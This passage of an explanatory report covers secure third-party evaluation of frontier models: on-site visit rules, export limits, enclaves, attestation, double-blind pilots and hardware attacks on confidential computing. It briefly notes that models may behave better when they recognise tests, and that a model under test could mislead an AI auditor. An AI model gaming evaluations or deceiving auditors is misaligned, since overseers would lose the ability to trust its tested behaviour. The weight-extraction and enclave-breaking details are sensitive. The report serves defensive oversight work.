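The machines stay disconnected but switched on so that investigators can examine their memory. Testing resumes only when both team leaders agree. Larkmoor extends the visit by the time lost, to remove any temptation to delay an awkward test with a false alarm.

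### Why the raw data has to stay inside

The testers' search for a hidden trigger depends on the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. These take up far more space than the answers do. Suppose Larkmoor's model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,384 values for every token. At two bytes per value, one token yields

100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes.

The text of that token takes up about four bytes. If the testers record the internal signals for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, they collect about 1.6 terabytes of data, nearly as much as the weights.

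| Data the testers keep | Size | Time to export at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 1.6 TB | 4.5 years |
| One layer, every token | 16 GB | 16 days |
| Every layer, last token of each prompt | 3.3 GB | 3 days |
| One layer, last token of each prompt | 33 MB | 47 minutes |
| One score per prompt | 4 KB | Less than a second |

Raising the limit for the first row would let through a file large enough to contain the weights. A reviewer couldn't easily tell the weights from a permitted file, because both would look like long lists of random numbers.

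The signals are also sensitive because a rival could use them to train a student model, and they may even reveal weights directly. Much of a model's work is multiplying lists of numbers by grids of weights. If a recording includes the numbers that enter and leave a grid of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, 16,384 sufficiently different tokens are in principle enough to calculate every weight in the grid. Rounding would make the results less exact, but the testers' recording has 500,000 tokens, and the extra tokens could reduce this error.

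The analysis therefore has to run on site. Larkmoor provides 20 terabytes of storage, enough for about a dozen recordings of this size, and lists the storage in the inventory of sensitive data. The testers use the recordings to train a small program that scores each prompt for signs of a trigger. Only the scores, a few charts and a description of the method need to leave the site.

Larkmoor limits the results of the whole visit to 50 megabytes, which is plenty for a long report and the text of the 1,000 prompts (about two megabytes). A thief who filled the allowance with weights would need 10,000 visits to remove even a 500-gigabyte compressed copy.

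A size limit doesn't protect short secrets, since a password fits on one line. A reviewer chosen by both sides therefore reads everything that will leave. Results have to be in plain text or simple tables, with scores rounded to three digits, because unnecessary digits can hide data. The reviewer redraws charts from the numbers, since an image file can also hide data. The reviewer can't read encrypted transcripts, so the testers decrypt them for the reviewer, who has promised not to show them to Larkmoor, and then encrypt the approved version again.

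The reviewer may remove passwords, code and details that would help an attacker, but may not remove a finding because it embarrasses the company. The reviewer gives a written reason for each refusal within two working days. The testers submit their first results in the third week so they have time to repeat an analysis if the reviewer rejects its output.

### Closing the visit

Larkmoor closes the testers' accounts on the last evening. The next morning, an engineer tries to log in to each account and records that the login fails. Hurel and colleagues also recommend looking for dormant evaluation accounts, which matters most if the testers received extra accounts for a particular experiment.

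Larkmoor wants to wipe the machines immediately, but the regulator may need the data to defend its conclusions, so the two sides make two encrypted copies of the approved transcripts, test code and logs. One leaves with the regulator, and the other goes into a safe at Larkmoor. The raw recordings are too large and too sensitive to leave the site, so they stay in the safe on sealed disks until the period for objections ends. Opening the safe requires one person from each side.

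Any version of the model that the testers fine-tuned is another full set of weights, so Larkmoor deletes it but keeps the training data and settings, which would let the two sides recreate a very similar version if they had to. Staff then destroy the encryption keys for the remaining disks, overwrite the disks, and check the serial numbers against the list from the first day. A tester watches and signs the list.

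The agreement gives Larkmoor 30 days to object to parts of the regulator's report. Larkmoor may ask the regulator to withhold details that would help someone steal the weights or misuse the model, but it can't change the conclusions. The regulator may delay describing a serious flaw for up to 90 days while Larkmoor fixes it. The regulator may publish how much time it had, what it could see and which requests the company refused. Apollo Research obtained a similar right in its pilot with OpenAI to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

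If the regulator and Larkmoor can't agree on whether to publish a passage, the person they named before the visit decides within ten days. That person needs enough technical knowledge to understand the objection and must not have worked for either side in the previous two years. Until then, the regulator can publish the rest of the report with a note that it has left something out. A regulator with legal powers to publish may still overrule the decision, and Larkmoor would then have to go to court to challenge it.

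## Giving deep access remotely through protected hardware

The visit to Larkmoor takes four testers away from their other work for a month, and the regulator's secret questions still pass through the memory of Larkmoor's servers. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that a machine's operator can't read it, could ease both problems. Evaluators could send their tests to a model running in a protected area, called an enclave, and get back only the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes wide academic agreement that secure infrastructure can allow deeper outside scrutiny, but also a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place.

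### How the weights get in and the results get out

The method relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each processor. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip can then produce an attestation, which is a signed list of hashes of the software it has loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure built on this. A version for a white-box evaluation at Larkmoor would have six steps:

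1. Larkmoor and the regulator agree on the software that runs the model, the functions for examining it, and a filter for the results. Each side builds the software from its source code and works out the hashes it should have.
2. Larkmoor starts the server. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the full list.
3. Larkmoor compares the list with the expected hashes and, if they all match, sends the enclave the key to the encrypted weights. The regulator makes the same check before sending the key to its questions.
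4. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions in protected memory, and the regulator's code runs the tests.
5. The filter applies the agreed limits to the results, encrypts them for the regulator and sends them out.
6. The server shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

In step 3, each side also sends a random number that the chip must include in its signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report. Both sides use a new public key in the report to encrypt what they send, so only that enclave can read it.

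The regulator may want to hide its code as well as its questions, but Larkmoor can't approve code it isn't allowed to read. Trask and colleagues solve this by limiting hidden code to a list of basic operations that both sides have approved, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. Software checks the hidden code against the list before either side approves it. The regulator can write and debug its code beforehand on a mock model, which has the same interface but none of the real weights.

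### Keeping the tests secret from the developer

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the problem that enclaves are meant to solve. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). Similarly, let P_E be the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M the information the owner requires from the evaluator. If these sets also overlap (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅), there is a mutual privacy problem.

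The model's internal signals fall into the first overlap. The second is less obvious because Larkmoor doesn't need to know the regulator's questions. However, it must check that the testers are staying within the agreed scope, and the easiest way is to read what they type.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for deeper access protect the developer but not the evaluator, even when evaluators work on the developer's own servers. This lack of protection already affects testing. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not run their fully private set through the company's API. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and weakened the pollution controls at other times. An AI developer usually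 knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one.

With an enclave, Larkmoor can enforce the scope without reading the questions. It approves the functions and the filter in advance, then sees only how many bytes leave. A filter can replace the on-site reviewer for scores and simple tables. Longer written results still need a reviewer, because a program can't reliably judge whether a paragraph gives away a trade secret.

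Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to help the auditors. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback but think the added independence may well justify it. The regulator could still get much of this help by showing Larkmoor's engineers a few decoy questions in the real format.

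### What the pilots have tried

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such collaborations, rehearsed the procedure with the old model GPT-2 and a five-row sample of a biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. The model and the questions were already public, so neither side risked anything. The institute could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

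The next pilot, announced in August 2026, used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators didn't see the weights.

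Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full procedure. To follow it fully, Google would have had to rewrite much of its software to use only open functions, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google vouched for the enclave as well as owning the model and running the cloud.

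The pilot is therefore good evidence that an enclave can keep test questions out of a developer's ordinary logs, and so keep them from ending up in its training data by accident. It is weaker evidence that an enclave would stop a developer determined to read the questions. The pilot also gave the evaluators only the model's outputs, so it didn't test deep access.

### The glass-box proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a way to give outside evaluators deep access to a model. It calls the design "de facto glass-box" because evaluators can see inside the model without holding its weights. The design combines confidential computing, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that supplies internal signals but no raw weights, and a controlled output channel that limits how much anyone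 can extract. The proposal offers three ways to deploy the system, each of which distributes trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. According to the proposal, confidential computing is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

In a related design from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, evaluators can record activations, calculate gradients, and see which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle a prompt. They can also steer the model by changing its activations as it runs, and watch how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need steering because models increasingly recognise tests. If an evaluator suppresses the model's internal signal that it is being tested and the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

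The limit on extraction matters because the evaluator's code could use these signals to calculate some of the weights. The simplest limit is a cap on the number of bytes each session can release. If the cap is *b* bytes, then *n* sessions can release at most *n* × *b* bytes of the weights through their results, whatever the code does. Suppose five evaluators each have four sessions a year with Larkmoor's model, capped at 50 megabytes a session. Even if they conspired, they could extract at most one gigabyte a year, so they would need 500 years to remove a 500-gigabyte compressed copy.

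The count of bytes released must continue across sessions, and restarting the server from an old backup must not reset it. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical standard, similarly notes that attestation can establish where a computation ran, but a separate check has to decide whether a release is still allowed, given what has already gone out. A byte limit does little to stop distillation or protect ideas. Fifty megabytes can hold about 12 million tokens of the model's reasoning, and a description of a new architecture might fit on a page.

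### How much slower the tests run

Tlaie and Farrell questioned whether such hardware could handle large models. Tlaie has since helped to test this at Pour Demain, using GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The evaluation used vllm-lens, a tool the UK AI Security Institute developed for studying a model's internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a blog post by the company that sells the enclave platform, so this is a vendor's account.

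Confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the evaluation tool attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma explain that the GPUs work at nearly full speed, but encryption slows their communication with the main processor. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, which needs little communication. The tool has to copy out activations between operations, so it turns the recording off, and the processor then sends hundreds of separate instructions per token.

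Turning the recording off adds far more delay than the encryption does. In the paper's timings for what appears to be another model, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use and 1.567 seconds with the tool but without confidential computing. With both, it took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as in ordinary use. An evaluator using the same tool on site would also face most of that delay. The encryption alone would lengthen a nine-day run to about 12 days, which is seldom a good reason to reject the method.

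Model size is a bigger obstacle. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says memory limits and slow speeds make it impractical to run a large model entirely inside an enclave. The GLM-5.1 test suggests this is too pessimistic for a model that fits on one machine. But Larkmoor's weights take up two terabytes, and eight H200s have only about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Larkmoor would need at least two machines with an encrypted connection between them, or a compressed model that might behave differently. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work.

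### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave is only as trustworthy as its chip. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hobbyist with physical access to a server can defeat the protection with a device that costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. By using the device to observe data passing between the processor and its memory, the researchers recovered the secret key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestations. With that key they could sign false reports, and they passed Nvidia's check while running programs with no protection. They also recovered secret keys from a protected program on a recent AMD processor.

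Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the weakness in current processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, Intel and AMD both say their products aren't meant to stop attacks that require physical access. The consequences for an evaluation depend on whose building the server is in.

| Location of the server | Who could tamper with it | What they could gain |
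|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | Developer's staff | The evaluator's questions, or a false report of which model ran |
| Evaluator's premises | Evaluator's staff, or a burglar | The weights |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company's technicians | All of these |

The server should therefore stay with the developer, which already has the weights, so attacking its own machine would give it no new access to them. There, the filter protects the weights from the evaluator, and the encryption mainly protects the evaluator's questions from the developer.

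A cloud provider that can open the server may not need the chip maker's help to break an enclave's guarantees. This weakens one of the main arguments for enclaves. Trask and colleagues write that the provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break those guarantees.

Forged reports are another danger for Larkmoor. A thief who extracts a key from any suitable server could use it to impersonate the enclave and request the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a server's location or accepting only particular chips known to be in secure places. Larkmoor does both by having its key server answer only listed chips in its own building, over an internal connection.

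Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, lists new flaws in these technologies every year from 2023 to 2025, including a 2024 attack that extracted model weights and a fault in how AMD checked updates to its chips' internal software. The regulator can require recent versions of that software but can't inspect them, because the lowest layers are secret. Both sides have to trust that the manufacturer is competent and that no government has secretly obtained its keys. Larkmoor can't rule out that the strongest states have done so, so it treats the enclave as one layer of defence and keeps its limits on outgoing data.

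### Questions nobody planned to ask

A fixed interface suits tests that evaluators can write in advance, but research on a model's internals often leads to tests they didn't plan. Suppose a tester notices an odd pattern in one layer and wants to disconnect part of the network to see what changes, but the interface has no function for that. Larkmoor must write one, both sides must read it, and the enclave must restart with new hashes. If this takes three days, five such requests use up 15 of the 20 days. In Larkmoor's on-site room, the tester might write the function in an afternoon.

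Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing speed does. Approving a broad set of basic functions once and letting testers combine them freely would reduce the delay, but Larkmoor would find it harder to predict what the combinations could reveal.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) suggests another possibility, an AI auditor that works inside the enclave. The auditor could investigate unexpected findings, while people outside would receive only its conclusions. But they would have to trust the auditor's judgement about evidence they can't see, and a model under test might mislead the auditor.

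### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An attestation can prove which weights ran in the enclave, but not that customers or Larkmoor's own staff use the same weights. To prove this to customers, Larkmoor could also run its public service in enclaves and publish the hashes. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service that publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of test results, so that users can check whether the model answering them passed. In its prototype, the tests cost 2.2 times as much as on an unprotected processor.

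Internal use is harder to check, because proof about one machine isn't evidence about the others. Larkmoor could attest a cautious model in the enclave while its researchers use a more dangerous one elsewhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres while keeping confidential data in the building. That could cover far more machines than an enclave does, but it is only a design so far. For now, the regulator has to choose the model version from the developer's inventory.

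### Choosing between remote and on-site access

The choice depends mostly on whether the evaluators can write their tests in advance and how far they trust the developer.

| Situation | Best access |
|---|---|
| The tests are ready, the results are small, and the evaluators trust the developer not to tamper with the server | Remote, through an enclave on the developer's premises |
| The evaluators don't yet know what they are looking for, or need to question staff | On site |
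| The questions must stay secret even from a dishonest developer, or the evaluators need strong proof of which model ran | Both, with an enclave on a server that the evaluators have inspected in person |
| The model is too large for any enclave that works today | On site |

Larkmoor and the regulator plan to use both once enclaves can hold the model. Two testers will visit for three nights, choose servers from a new delivery, record each chip's identity, and seal the cases. They will choose new servers because a key someone had already extracted would still work after the cases were sealed. At the travel prices used earlier, the trip will cost about $5,100, roughly a ninth as much as a full visit.

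The regulator can then run its standard tests remotely on every important training snapshot. If a result is strange, a full team visits to investigate. If a seal breaks or a chip changes, the regulator stops sending questions to the server until one of its own people has examined it.
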